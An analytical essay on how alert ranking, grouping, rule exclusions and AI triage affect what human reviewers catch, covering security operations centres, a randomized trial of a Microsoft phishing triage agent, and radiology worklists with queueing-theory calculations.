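The best evidence that needless alerts hide real attacks comes from *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020), though its purpose was to find a way to measure a centre's performance when nobody knows which attacks it has missed. The software inserts traffic from a simulated attack into the network traffic that the centre monitors, then compares the analysts' reports with the known facts of the attack. Because these seeded items enter before the detector, they test every step from detection to the analyst's report.

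To check that the method could detect a small change, the researchers had 124 master's students work in 63 groups at a university's operations centre. Some groups used the detection software's default set of about 19,700 rules. The others worked with 14% of these switched off, mostly rules about minor policy violations that this university didn't care about, such as using chat programs. Over 50 minutes, every group faced the same two attacks, one of which raised several high-priority alerts while the other raised exactly one. The disabled rules played no part in detecting either attack.

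Groups with fewer irrelevant alerts had about three times the odds of reporting the single-alert attack (*p* = 0.03), but there was no clear difference for the attack with several alerts. This makes sense, because an analyst who overlooks one of several alerts can still notice the next. At least one attack was reported by 71% of groups with the reduced rules and 57% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

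The students knew that at least one attack was coming and faced no penalty for false reports. Both conditions encourage people to report attacks on weaker evidence, so real analysts might miss more. Rosso and colleagues also chose to disable rules that neither attack would trigger. The experiment included no attack that only the disabled rules could detect, so it measured the benefit of removing alerts but not the risk of missing attacks as a result.

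### Ranking alerts by risk

A centre can also keep all its alerts and change their order. In a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of analysts said they processed alerts by severity, using the level that comes with each detection rule. Risk-based alerting, which users of the security software Splunk helped to popularise, adds information about other activity on the same computer or account. Usually, the software sums the risk and shows analysts a case only once the total passes a threshold.

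Companies have reported impressive results, such as a rise in the share of true alerts from 7% to 33%, or 80% fewer alerts. Neither figure shows how many attacks ended up below the threshold. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic evaluation. They dropped the threshold and used the scores to rank every alert, which let them measure how well the method works for any amount of reading. Five rules contribute to an alert's score:

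- Severity raises the score of an alert whose detection rule has a high level.
- Accumulation raises it when many alerts involve the same computer or address within a short time.
- Variety counts how many different detection rules have fired there, because a broken program tends to set off one rule repeatedly while an attack in several steps sets off several.
- Rarity favours kinds of alert that seldom occur.
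- Aperiodicity favours alerts that don't recur on a schedule, since routine jobs often run at the same time each day.

The final score is a weighted average in which variety over about an hour received the most weight (44% on average), followed by accumulation over about a minute (24%). Neither rarity nor aperiodicity reliably beat chance on its own. In some datasets, ranking by rarity put nearly all the true alerts at the bottom, presumably because the attack had raised so many alerts of the same kind.

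Uetz and colleagues tested the ranking on eight sets of alerts, choosing the weights for each set from the other seven so that they weren't tuned on the alerts used to test them. They measured ranking quality by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. AUROC is 0.5 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone.

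### What an AUROC of 0.92 means at the top of the list

A score of 0.92 means that the average true alert ranks below 8% of the false ones. In the earlier worked queue, with 499 false alerts, that is about 40. In the Illinois centre, with 13,800 alerts a day left after automatic blocking, it would be about 1,100.

AUROC also gives equal weight to every part of the list, including parts that nobody reads. Suppose true alerts are very rare and two rankings both have an AUROC of 0.92. The first places every true alert just below the top 8% of false ones. The second places 84% of the true alerts at the top and scatters the other 16% at random among the false ones. An analyst who reads the top 5% of the list finds no true alerts with the first ranking and about 85% of them with the second.

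If the scores of true and false alerts follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a d-prime of about 2, the value for the reviewer in the first worked example. An AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to about 0.8. The share of true alerts that an analyst reaches would then be:

| Share of the list read | Severity alone (0.72) | Combined score (0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 7% | 37% |
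| Top 10% | 32% | 76% |
| Top 50% | 80% | 98% |

The better ranking helps most when analysts have little time, but a team that can read only 1% of its alerts would still not reach most of the true ones.

Results in some of the datasets were better than this. In one with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the top 10% of the combined ranking contained 43 of the true alerts, compared with an average of 28.6 when sorting by severity. In another, with 51 true alerts among 1,819, it contained 50, compared with an average of 7.7. The severity figures are averages because many alerts share the same severity level and their order within it is arbitrary. But the combined score's AUROC was about 0.99 or higher in both of these datasets, and only 0.73 in the worst of the eight. Even in the first dataset, analysts who read the top 10% would see about 20 false alerts for each true one.

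The data also differ from an ordinary queue. Only one of the eight sets contains a real company's everyday activity, and its attack was simulated. In six of the eight, more than 10% of alerts were true, and in one of those, 98% were. AUROC doesn't depend directly on prevalence, but the accumulation and variety rules might do worse amid years of messy real activity than in a test network run for a few hours or days. The rules also offer little help with an attack that raises only one alert, such as the one that Rosso and colleagues' students tended to miss.

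The best version is also slow, because it scores each alert partly by what happens after it. Analysts must wait, for example, half an hour before they see the ranking. That delay would have been acceptable in the Illinois break-in, where nobody recognised the attack for over three hours. For centres that need scores immediately, Uetz and colleagues suggest using only earlier alerts. The average AUROC then falls to 0.75, which is hardly better than sorting by severity, though they call the loss manageable.

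No analysts took part in the evaluation, so it measures only how many true alerts a person would reach, assuming that every alert takes equally long to read. The catch rate is the share of true alerts reached multiplied by the share of those that analysts recognise. If analysts recognised 69% of the true alerts they opened, as the 86% group did in Layman and Roden's experiment, their catch rate in the first dataset would be 67% with the combined score and 45% with severity alone. But recognition may vary along the list, because true alerts are about ten times as common in the top tenth of that dataset as they are overall, and a low score can reassure analysts. Analysts who distrust the scores may keep reading the bottom of the list and lose the time the ranking was meant to save. Uetz and colleagues call for user studies on such questions, and a trial with reported phishing emails has separated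 the effect of order from that of labels.

### Grouping alerts into incidents

An attack often raises many alerts, but ranking still leaves an analyst to review them one at a time. A malicious email, an unusual login and a large transfer of files may each look ordinary alone, but together they suggest that someone has stolen a password and is copying data. Software that merges related alerts into one incident can show this sequence and shorten the queue. In the Illinois break-in, it could have replaced about 1,100 alerts with a single case. The number of alerts on that server was itself a strong clue, since a server averaged 0.14 alerts over four hours.

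The risk of grouping is that one wrong verdict closes every alert in the group. Suppose an attack raises five alerts and analysts recognise 70% of the true alerts they open. If they judged the five independently, they would miss all of them 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If they judged a single grouped incident with the same skill, they would miss the attack 30% of the time. This comparison overstates the risk, because an analyst who misreads one alert is likely to misread similar ones, and because the context should make a grouped incident easier to recognise. Five separate alerts also take longer to read, and a busy team may never open some of them. Still, separate alerts give analysts more chances to notice an attack, which may have helped Rosso and colleagues' students notice the noisier one.

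Grouping can also discard information that analysts need. When an outsider scanned many computers in Illinois, the monitor combined the events into one alert and left out the list of targets, so Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the alerts. They raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000 by searching separate connection logs, but the centre deletes those logs after two years. An analyst who closes such an alert as a routine scan may not know that the targets included a vulnerable server.

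DeepCASE, a system from 2022, groups events that occurred in similar circumstances and asks analysts to label a whole group at once. Ndichu and colleagues class it among the few systems with field evidence that involves analysts. They report that it cut workload by 90.53% and underestimated risk in less than 0.001% of cases. The importance of that error rate depends on what the cases are. If they include all events, and only 0.01% of events are harmful, the underestimated cases could include up to a tenth of the harmful ones.

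The evidence for most other grouping methods comes from benchmarks that test whether software can reconstruct a known attack. Some of these methods use graphs to link alerts through shared computers, users and programs. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a minority of papers on graph-based methods report processing delay, memory use or analyst time saved. A useful trial would give analysts the same injected attacks in grouped and ungrouped form, and count the attacks they caught and the incidents they wrongly closed.

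### Exceptions that nobody removes

An analyst who keeps getting alerts about the same benign activity can ask for an exception to the rule that raises them. For instance, one Windows rule raises an alert when someone deletes important scheduled tasks. Microsoft's antivirus program removes and replaces its own tasks during upgrades, which set off the rule each time until a maintainer added an exception. An exception saves time for everyone who uses the rule, but unlike an override, it applies to every future event that matches, and nobody will see those events in the queue.

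In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) tracked how these exceptions changed over nine years in Sigma, a public collection of more than 3,000 detection rules that many organisations use. Their program compared successive versions of each rule and recorded whether its exceptions had grown without a matching increase in what it detects.

Maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exceptions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 ended up wider. The average number of exceptions per rule grew from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the total didn't rise merely because there were more rules.

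Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimated how long exceptions last using survival analysis, which can include recent exceptions that may yet be removed. About 90% were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. Of the removals, 76% happened in the first year. Exceptions probably last because people usually review a rule when it raises too many alerts, and an exception stops those alerts.

Seventy-one exceptions applied to a rule that was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique, which is where a mistake would matter most. Maintainers had removed just 8 of these, and the data show no sign that they removed them sooner than exceptions to rules with a backup.

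Dhananjeyan checked a sample by hand, without seeing the maintainers' reasons, and found that about 83% of the changes the program had flagged were real narrowings. The program had found an estimated 91% of all narrowings. No second person checked his labels. The program misses some kinds of narrowing, such as replacing two specific exceptions with one broad one, so the true imbalance between additions and withdrawals could be larger.

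A long-standing exception isn't necessarily harmful. If the antivirus program still replaces its tasks at every upgrade, the exception for it should stay. The study counts changes to rules, not missed attacks. Also, the maintainers of a public collection respond to complaints from many organisations, whereas a single centre adjusts rules for its own network. But a centre that adopts the collection inherits its exceptions, including some for software it has never used. Those exceptions create blind spots without reducing the centre's needless alerts.

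This loss doesn't show up in the override rate or the number of unopened alerts, because an excluded event never becomes an alert. A centre could log excluded events and review a sample, as a hospital could with hidden warnings. It could also give each exception an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify renewing it. Injected attacks would test the exceptions too, if some of the attacks resemble the activity the exceptions were written for.

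## Reported phishing emails: a trial that separated queue order from labels

Many companies give employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. An analyst then decides whether each reported message is phishing, an attempt to trick the reader into giving away a password, paying a false invoice or opening a harmful file. Most reported messages are newsletters or other harmless mail. Microsoft sells an AI agent that judges the reports before an analyst does. Microsoft says the agent closes the alerts it considers false alarms and leaves the malicious ones open for a person to investigate.

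A phishing triage agent can put the suspicious emails first, label each one with a verdict, and impose a cut-off, all at once. Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested such an agent with 167 professional security analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, using a design that can partly separate these effects.

### One queue in three versions

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had judged 11 of them malicious, or about 12%. Each analyst received 25 emails, five of them malicious, and called each one malicious or not, with no chance to go back. For every email they could open screenshots, the message text, a list of links and any attachments. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

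- The control group (52 analysts) got the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The order-only group (59 analysts, called "Blind" in the paper) got the five emails that the agent had flagged first, then the other 20. They saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had arranged the queue.
- The labelled group (56 analysts, called "Aware") got the same order, along with the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation. They also learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

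Every analyst had to judge all 25 emails, so no group worked under the product's rule of closing unflagged emails unread. Bono calculated the effect of that rule afterwards by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to see how analysts would respond. To plant a miss, he took a malicious email, reversed the agent's verdict and attached a reassuring explanation from a harmless email. For example, a phishing message that posed as Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He made false alarms from harmless emails in the same way. Every queue had one planted error of each type. The first five places held four malicious emails and the false alarm, and the other 20 held 19 harmless emails and the miss. The agent therefore seemed to flag 80%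 of malicious emails and to be right about 80% of its flags, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples.

Participants earned four points for correctly labeling a malicious email and one for correctly labeling a harmless one. With one malicious email for every four harmless ones, a neutral criterion was the best policy under this scoring. Participants who completed the task in good faith earned $35 to $85, depending on their speed ranking multiplied by their accuracy ranking, so speed counted as much as accuracy.

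### Where the factor of 6.5 comes from

If the labelled group had read only the flagged emails, they would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure assumes a perfect agent and a prevalence of 12%. With the planted errors the factor falls to 5.0, and if the prevalence is 20% as well, it falls to 3.1.

Most of the gain comes from opening fewer harmless emails. At 12% prevalence, an analyst who reads everything opens about 8.5 emails for each malicious one. If a perfect agent closed all the harmless emails, she would open only one. She would then find 8.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, even if she were no better or faster at judging each email. The calculated factor is lower partly because the labelled analysts spent longer on malicious emails than the control group.

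To measure the labels' contribution, Bono repeated the calculation with the order-only group's answers. He attributes about 83% of the gain to leaving the other emails unread and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. In the paper's introduction, he credits the 83% to the agent's ability to "prioritize the queue", but the calculation measures the effect of a cut-off. Reordering alone saves an analyst time only if she stops early, because she would otherwise read the same emails in a different order.

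Finds per minute also doesn't account for the malicious emails the agent misses, because Bono's formula includes the agent's precision but not its catch rate. An agent with the same precision that flagged only one in ten malicious emails would get the same score, even though it closed the other nine unread.

Microsoft (2026) nevertheless advertises that analysts with the agent "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails", and credits "independent randomized controlled studies". The matching figures suggest that the claim refers to Bono's trial, which wasn't independent. The control group in that trial caught 79% of the malicious emails, so analysts with the agent couldn't have found 6.5 times as many.

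Microsoft also advertises verdicts that are 77% more accurate. In Bono's paper, this is the rise in the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, from 0.53 to 0.93. The higher score assumes a perfect agent that closes every harmless email, which makes precision 100% because the analyst has none left to flag wrongly. With perfect precision, the control group's catch rate of 79% would already give an F1 score of 0.88. In CRN's *Microsoft's Rob Lefferts On Rise Of AI Attacks*, Lefferts, a Microsoft executive, attributes the 77% to people working better without constant drudgery. The trial can't support that explanation, because every analyst in it read the whole queue.

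Labelled analysts spent 2.8 minutes on a malicious email, and the control group spent 1.9. On a harmless email, labelled analysts spent 1.8 minutes and the control group 2.4, a difference that could be chance. The groups' total times did not differ reliably. The paper's table gives the times per email in seconds, but nobody could open a folder of evidence and judge it that fast. The table also gives about 50 for the labelled group's whole queue, which matches 5 malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8, so the unit must be minutes.

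Bono takes the extra minutes on malicious emails as a sign that the labels directed attention where it was needed. However, four of the five malicious emails came at the start of the labelled group's queue, while the control group saw theirs throughout the queue. People tend to be slow on the first few items of an unfamiliar task. Reading times for the order-only group would show how much of the difference came from position, but Bono doesn't report them.

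### How far analysts followed the verdicts

| Agent's verdict on the email | Control group called it malicious | Labelled group called it malicious | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 82% | 88% | 0.37 |
| "Malicious", wrong | 48% | 54% | 0.57 |
| "Not malicious", correct | 35% | 14% | 0.009 |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 83% | 54% | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw labels missed the malicious email wrongly labelled "not malicious" 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group, who saw no labels. Each analyst had only one such email, so these rates represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 12 to 46 percentage points, but excludes zero.

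The labelled group also raised far fewer false alarms on emails that the agent had judged harmless. Rough signal detection estimates, calculated from group averages, suggest that these analysts were stricter about calling such emails phishing, with a criterion of about 0.5 compared with −0.3 in the control group. Their discriminability on these emails was almost the same, at about 1.2 compared with 1.3. A "not malicious" verdict thus did little to help people tell phishing from harmless mail.

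Becoming stricter was reasonable given what the reviewers knew. They had learned that only one in 20 such emails was malicious, and under the trial's points system their best criterion would have been above 1. By that standard, they deferred to the verdicts less than they should have, and they still caught more than half of the planted misses.

For the wrong "malicious" verdicts, the difference between 54% and 48% could easily be due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from about −13 to 25 points, so the trial could easily have missed considerable deference, although Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. These emails also looked suspicious to begin with, since the control group called 48% of them malicious but only 35% of the other harmless emails. If analysts do resist "malicious" verdicts more than "not malicious" ones, one reason may be that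 they had heard the "malicious" verdicts were less reliable.

### A hundred malicious emails

The effects are easier to compare in a larger queue with the trial's proportions. Suppose employees report 500 emails, of which 100 are malicious, and the agent flags 80 of the malicious ones along with 20 harmless ones. Labelled analysts who read everything would catch 80 × 0.88 + 20 × 0.54, or about 81. The same calculation for the other ways of working gives:

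| | Emails read | Malicious emails caught | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent, analysts read everything | 500 | 82 | 143 |
| Labels, analysts read everything | 500 | 81 | 64 |
| Labels, analysts read only flagged emails | 100 | 70 | 11 |
| Agent's verdicts stand without review | 0 | 80 | 20 |

The labels hardly change the number of malicious emails caught, because analysts catch about five more among the flagged emails and about six fewer among the rest. They do cut false alarms by more than half. If analysts then close the unflagged emails unread, they catch 11 fewer malicious emails.

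The analysts' review of the flagged emails looks surprisingly poor. They clear 9 of the agent's 20 false alarms but wrongly dismiss about 10 of its 80 correct flags. On these figures, a company that considers a miss worse than a false alarm would do better to block every flagged email automatically. The comparison may be unfair to the analysts, because the planted false alarms came from only five emails, which looked more suspicious than most harmless mail. Analysts also do things the trial didn't measure, such as finding out who else clicked the link.

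Bono argues that showing analysts the emails the agent has judged harmless has little benefit. At 1.8 minutes each, the 400 unflagged emails would take about 12 hours to review and yield the 11 extra catches, or roughly one an hour. The 100 flagged emails would take less than five hours and yield 70. Whether a catch is worth an hour of review depends on the harm the email could do. It seems worth an hour to catch one that might expose the payroll system, though a team may not have the time.

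The agent helps a great deal when time is short. An unaided analyst would need about 19 hours to read the whole queue, so in five hours of reading in random order she would catch about 21 malicious emails instead of 70. But a ranked queue gives the same benefit without closing any emails, and she can read the remaining ones if she has time.

A company could also show the agent's verdict only on flagged emails, though the trial didn't test this. If analysts then caught 83% of the agent's misses, as the control group did, the total would be about 87. The real figure would probably be lower, because analysts would soon realise that unmarked emails were probably harmless, and because malicious emails would be rare in that part of the queue.

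### Does closing emails unread reduce protection?

Bono writes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs". With the planted errors included, the calculated catch rate was 70% for analysts who had labels and read only flagged emails, compared with 79% for the control group. (The 82 in the example above is slightly higher because Bono's tables give slightly different catch rates for the control group.) After he adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap was four points and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.497).

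The difference in catch rate among the 108 analysts was not significant, but the reported *p*-value implies a confidence interval from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8, so the result does not show that the difference is zero. One of the paper's research questions was whether the catch rate would stay within about three points of manual review, but Bono reports no test of that. Ruling out a loss of more than three points would require roughly 15 times as many analysts, even if the true difference were zero.

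The adjustment is hard to follow. Bono made it because analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 points more than others, and the labelled group had fewer of them (11 of 56, against 16 of 52 in the control group). That imbalance should change the gap by about one point, but the adjustment reduced it by about five.

If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and closes the rest, analysts can catch at most 80%, about what the control group caught without help. If analysts recognise 88% of the flagged ones, the agent must flag at least 90% of all malicious emails for the combination to match manual review. It flagged all 11 in the original set, but with so few emails, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate extends down to about 72%. The 80% from Microsoft's larger samples is a better guide, and at that level, closing emails appears to reduce the number of malicious emails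 caught.

The planted misses might exaggerate that harm. Bono made them from emails the agent had correctly identified as phishing, so they may have been easier for people to identify too. The agent's real misses are probably subtler, and an unaided analyst might catch far fewer than 83% of them. On the other hand, an explanation the agent writes for an email fits it better than a borrowed one, so real explanations could be more reassuring.

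A second AI may not catch what the first one misses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared five AI approaches to triage on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. All five dismissed the same 26 attacks. AIDA, the system the paper proposes, sent 23 of these to analysts. The paper links many wrong dismissals to investigations in which the AI had retrieved no records. Attacks that look harmless because a search returned nothing are different from subtle phishing, and a person with access to the right logs might well recognise them.

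Microsoft's agent can learn when analysts correct its verdicts on reported emails, but analysts can correct verdicts only on the emails they open. If they open mostly flagged emails, their corrections will cover the agent's false alarms and rarely its misses. Having experts re-review a random sample of the closed emails would supply the missing corrections and measure how much phishing the agent closes. At the rates in the example, about 1 in 20 closed emails would be malicious, so a sample of 200 should contain about ten.

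### What order does without labels

Only one of the last 20 emails in the ranked queue was malicious (5%), compared with 20% throughout the control group's queue. If people are less willing to call an email malicious when malicious emails are rare, some analysts in the labelled group could have missed the planted email even without the reassuring label. The 29-point gap between the labelled and control groups therefore combines the effects of the label and the order.

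The order-only group could have separated the effects of order and label. If its analysts missed the planted email about 17% of the time, the label would account for nearly all of the gap. A miss rate near 46% would suggest that the order was responsible. Bono gives no accuracy figures for this group in the results or the appendix, although he must have the data. We would learn more about ranked queues from that miss rate than from the factor of 6.5.

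No independent team appears to have repeated the trial as of October 2026, and most related work on security alerts varies labels or explanations but not order. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) reported that misleading confidence scores greatly increased missed attacks, but the result came from a simulation that assumed such scores would make analysts stricter. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for a university's security centre, and analysts reused its drafts in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. The study was observational and had no planted errors, so it can't show whether the drafts were good enough to reuse that often or the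 analysts deferred to them.

The largest test of order alone comes from research on search engines, in which people judge whether the documents returned for a search are relevant. Sakai, Tao and Zeng (2022), in *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, collected eight judgements on each of 32,375 topic-document pairs. For half of the judgements, the documents that many search systems had ranked highly came first, and for the other half the order was random. Assessors took about as long per document and agreed with one another about as often either way. But the ranked order tended to make them favour the documents that many systems had ranked highly, although no label identified these.

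If the same happened with phishing, analysts would be more willing to call an email malicious when it came early in a ranked queue. Unlike Bono's analysts, the assessors could go back and change their answers, which should weaken any effect of order. The study also had no independent record of which documents were relevant, so it measures consistency rather than a catch rate.

Sakai and colleagues review smaller experiments suggesting that early items can change the standard people apply. In a 1988 study by Eisenberg and Barry, people who read 15 document descriptions from most to least relevant tended to underrate the first ones, apparently to keep the highest scores in reserve. Scholer and colleagues found in 2013 that the relevance of the first 20 documents affected ratings of the next 28. An analyst who has just read four obvious phishing emails may likewise find a subtle one less suspicious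 than she otherwise would. A yes-or-no decision leaves less room for such shifts than a seven-point scale, because it has no top scores to hold in reserve.

*Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence* (O'Neill, Xi and colleagues, 2020) tested labels and queue order separately in hospitals, using head scans that might show bleeding. The software first announced suspected bleeding in an on-screen widget, then flagged the scan in the radiologists' worklist, and finally moved flagged scans up the list. According to the abstract reproduced under *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, neither the widget nor the flag alone reduced waiting times. Once the software changed the order, scans with suspected bleeding waited 12.0 minutes on average and the others 15.5. Only reordering, then, got urgent cases read sooner, but waiting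 times don't measure whether the radiologists recognised more of the bleeding.

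## Mammogram worklists: reading order, batches and AI risk scores

In breast screening, nearly every item in the queue is harmless, and somebody normally reads all of them. English screening centres group the mammograms that one machine takes in a day into a batch, which typically covers about 40 women. Two qualified readers read each batch and decide which women to recall for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group settles the case. Researchers can change the order of a batch without changing the mammograms or the staff, so these centres are a good place to test whether people miss more as they work through a queue.

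### The same batch in opposite orders

Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this at 46 centres with 360 readers and about 1.2 million women. They expected a vigilance decrement, in which a reader catches fewer cancers towards the end of a batch. Two readers working in the same order would both be least alert for the women at the end. If one worked backwards, women at either end would get at least one fresh reader, who should recall some women the tired reader clears. Disagreements, recalls and detected cancers should therefore all rise.

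Software randomly assigned each batch to one of two groups when a reader opened it. The two readers used the same order in half of the batches and opposite orders in the other half. Both readers worked backwards through some of the same-order batches, so that nobody could guess the group from the direction.

| | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 597,505 | 596,642 |
| Cancers detected | 5,212 (0.87%) | 5,272 (0.88%) |
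| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Women on whom the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Older records from eight centres had suggested that opposite orders might reveal one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which just excludes a gain of that size. But readers departed from the plan for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which would have diluted a real effect. At most centres the second reader could also look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid it.

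The first readers' decisions are more direct evidence against fatigue within a batch. Their odds of detecting a cancer were about 1% lower for the 40th woman than for the first, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 5% higher. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes. In laboratory tasks the decline is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes, so much of it should have appeared by the end of a batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that specialists may be less prone to the decline, or that people have different incentives in a laboratory than at work. The trial does not measure the effect of being tired before opening the batch, since a reader would then be equally tired for the first woman and the last.

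### Fewer recalls later in the batch

The share of women whom the first reader wanted to recall did fall, from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the 40th position. Part of this fall arose because women early in a batch differed from later ones in age and previous screening. The odds of recall fell by 17% over 40 cases before adjustment for these differences and by 11% after it.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that batches of up to 60 are likely to be beneficial, because readers recall fewer healthy women and detect as many cancers. That would mean readers get better at telling cancer from healthy tissue as they go, perhaps because each scan gives them something to compare the next with. But they may just become stricter about whom they recall. If a reader starts by catching 85% of cancers and wrongly recalling 5.6% of healthy women, then becomes strict enough to wrongly recall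 only 3.8%, her catch rate falls to about 80% unless she also gets better at telling the two apart. That relative fall of 6% is just inside the confidence interval, so even a trial of this size can't quite rule out that readers reduce false alarms by missing a few more cancers. The researchers also planned this analysis only after the trial, so it is exploratory.

Other studies of batching have also found fewer recalls. Burnside and colleagues (2005) compared 7,984 mammograms that American radiologists read in a busy practice with frequent interruptions to 1,538 that they read after the practice introduced uninterrupted batches. The recall rate fell from 20.1% to 16.2%, and the cancer detection rate did not change, according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues. The detection finding is weak because, at the average American rate of 4.2 cancers per 1,000 women, 1,538 mammograms would yield only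 six or seven cancers. Even a halving of the rate would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The practice also introduced batches and ended interruptions at the same time, so either change could have reduced recalls.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, radiologists at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston switched from real-time to batch reading. They found cancers at a similar rate and recalled fewer women, according to AuntMinnie's *COVID-19 shows that offline mammography reading reduces recall rates*. Recalls fell most among radiologists who had previously recalled the most women. Some of that drop would be expected even if batching had no benefit, because radiologists with unusually high recall rates in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. Abbey and colleagues (2024) also linked reading tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, in sequence with fewer false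 positives and faster reading, according to EMJ's *Batch Reading in Breast Cancer Screening Cuts False Positives and Speeds Diagnosis*.

Batching in these studies means reading similar scans one after another. Each woman still gets her own decision, so wrongly clearing one scan doesn't clear the rest. With merged security alerts, a single wrong decision would dismiss the whole group.

### What a priority queue does to waiting times

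The order of the English batches was unrelated to risk. In emergency radiology, by contrast, software moves scans with a suspected stroke or blood clot to the front of the queue, because a patient can die while the scan waits. Queueing theory describes how this reordering affects everyone's wait.

Take one radiologist who finishes the scan in hand before she starts another, and suppose that all scans take equally long on average. Let *b* be the share of her time that she spends reading, and *a* the share that she spends on flagged scans. Let *R* be the average time left on the scan in hand when a new one arrives, counted as zero if she is idle. Then, as Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives,

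average wait of a flagged scan = *R* / (1 − *a*)

average wait of any other scan = *R* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*))

A newly flagged scan waits *R* for the reader to finish the current scan, then waits for the flagged scans ahead of it. If flagged scans wait *W* on average, the ones already in line need *aW* of reading time. So *W* = *R* + *aW*, which gives the first formula, *W* = *R*/(1 − *a*). An unflagged scan waits for everything ahead of it and for flagged scans that arrive later and overtake it, which adds the second factor. Without ranking, every scan waits *R*/(1 − *b*).

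If flagged scans take up a tenth of the radiologist's time (*a* = 0.1), the waits are:

| Share of her time in use (*b*) | No ranking | Flagged scans | Other scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0*R* | 1.1*R* | 2.2*R* |
| 0.90 | 10.0*R* | 1.1*R* | 11.1*R* |
| 0.95 | 20.0*R* | 1.1*R* | 22.2*R* |

Ranking therefore helps most in a busy department. At *b* = 0.9, if scans take 10 minutes to read on average and reading times vary as the standard queueing model assumes, *R* is 9 minutes. Flagged scans wait an average of 10 minutes instead of 90, and the others wait 100.

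The average wait over all scans remains 90 minutes. Virtamo gives the general rule, Leonard Kleinrock's conservation theorem, under which shortening one group's wait must lengthen another's. This trade-off is good when the software flags few scans. If the software flagged half of all scans (*a* = 0.45), flagged scans would wait 1.8*R* and the rest 18.2*R*.

The software shortens the wait only for patients it flags, whether or not they have clots. If it flags 90% of patients with clots, the average wait for all patients with clots falls from 10*R* to 2.1*R* in the example with *b* = 0.9. But the 10% whose clots it misses wait 11.1*R*, longer than they would have without the software. This harms them much less than a cut-off would, because a radiologist still reads their scans eventually.

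### Predicted and measured delays

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates this software, has built models of the trade-off. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a flagged scan interrupts the radiologist at once. With one radiologist and 10 minutes per scan, it reports that patients with the disease save about 2 minutes in a quiet clinic (*b* = 0.3) and about an hour in a busy one (*b* = 0.8). The saving does grow as the clinic gets busier, but an hour is too much for those inputs, because the average wait without ranking would be only 40 minutes. The standard formulas give a saving of about 36 minutes.

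That model covers one disease and one device, but the FDA has cleared more than 87 such devices and some hospitals use several. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, therefore simulated queues with several urgent conditions. In the simplest case, software flags blocked brain arteries, but nothing flags bleeding on the brain's surface. With a radiologist who was busy 80% of the time and took 30 minutes per scan, patients with blocked arteries saved the most waiting time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of scans without a blockage. At that point, patients with bleeding waited up to about 15 minutes longer. When the software flagged still more scans, the time saved for blocked arteries shrank and the delay for bleeding grew to about 50 minutes. A manufacturer who tests only the target disease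 would miss this delay.

A hospital with several devices can put all flagged scans in one group, or rank them by the urgency of the suspected condition. Mastrianni and colleagues found that ranking by urgency generally saves more time for the most urgent condition but delays the others further. They modelled a single radiologist to estimate the largest possible gains and delays, so departments with more staff should see smaller effects.

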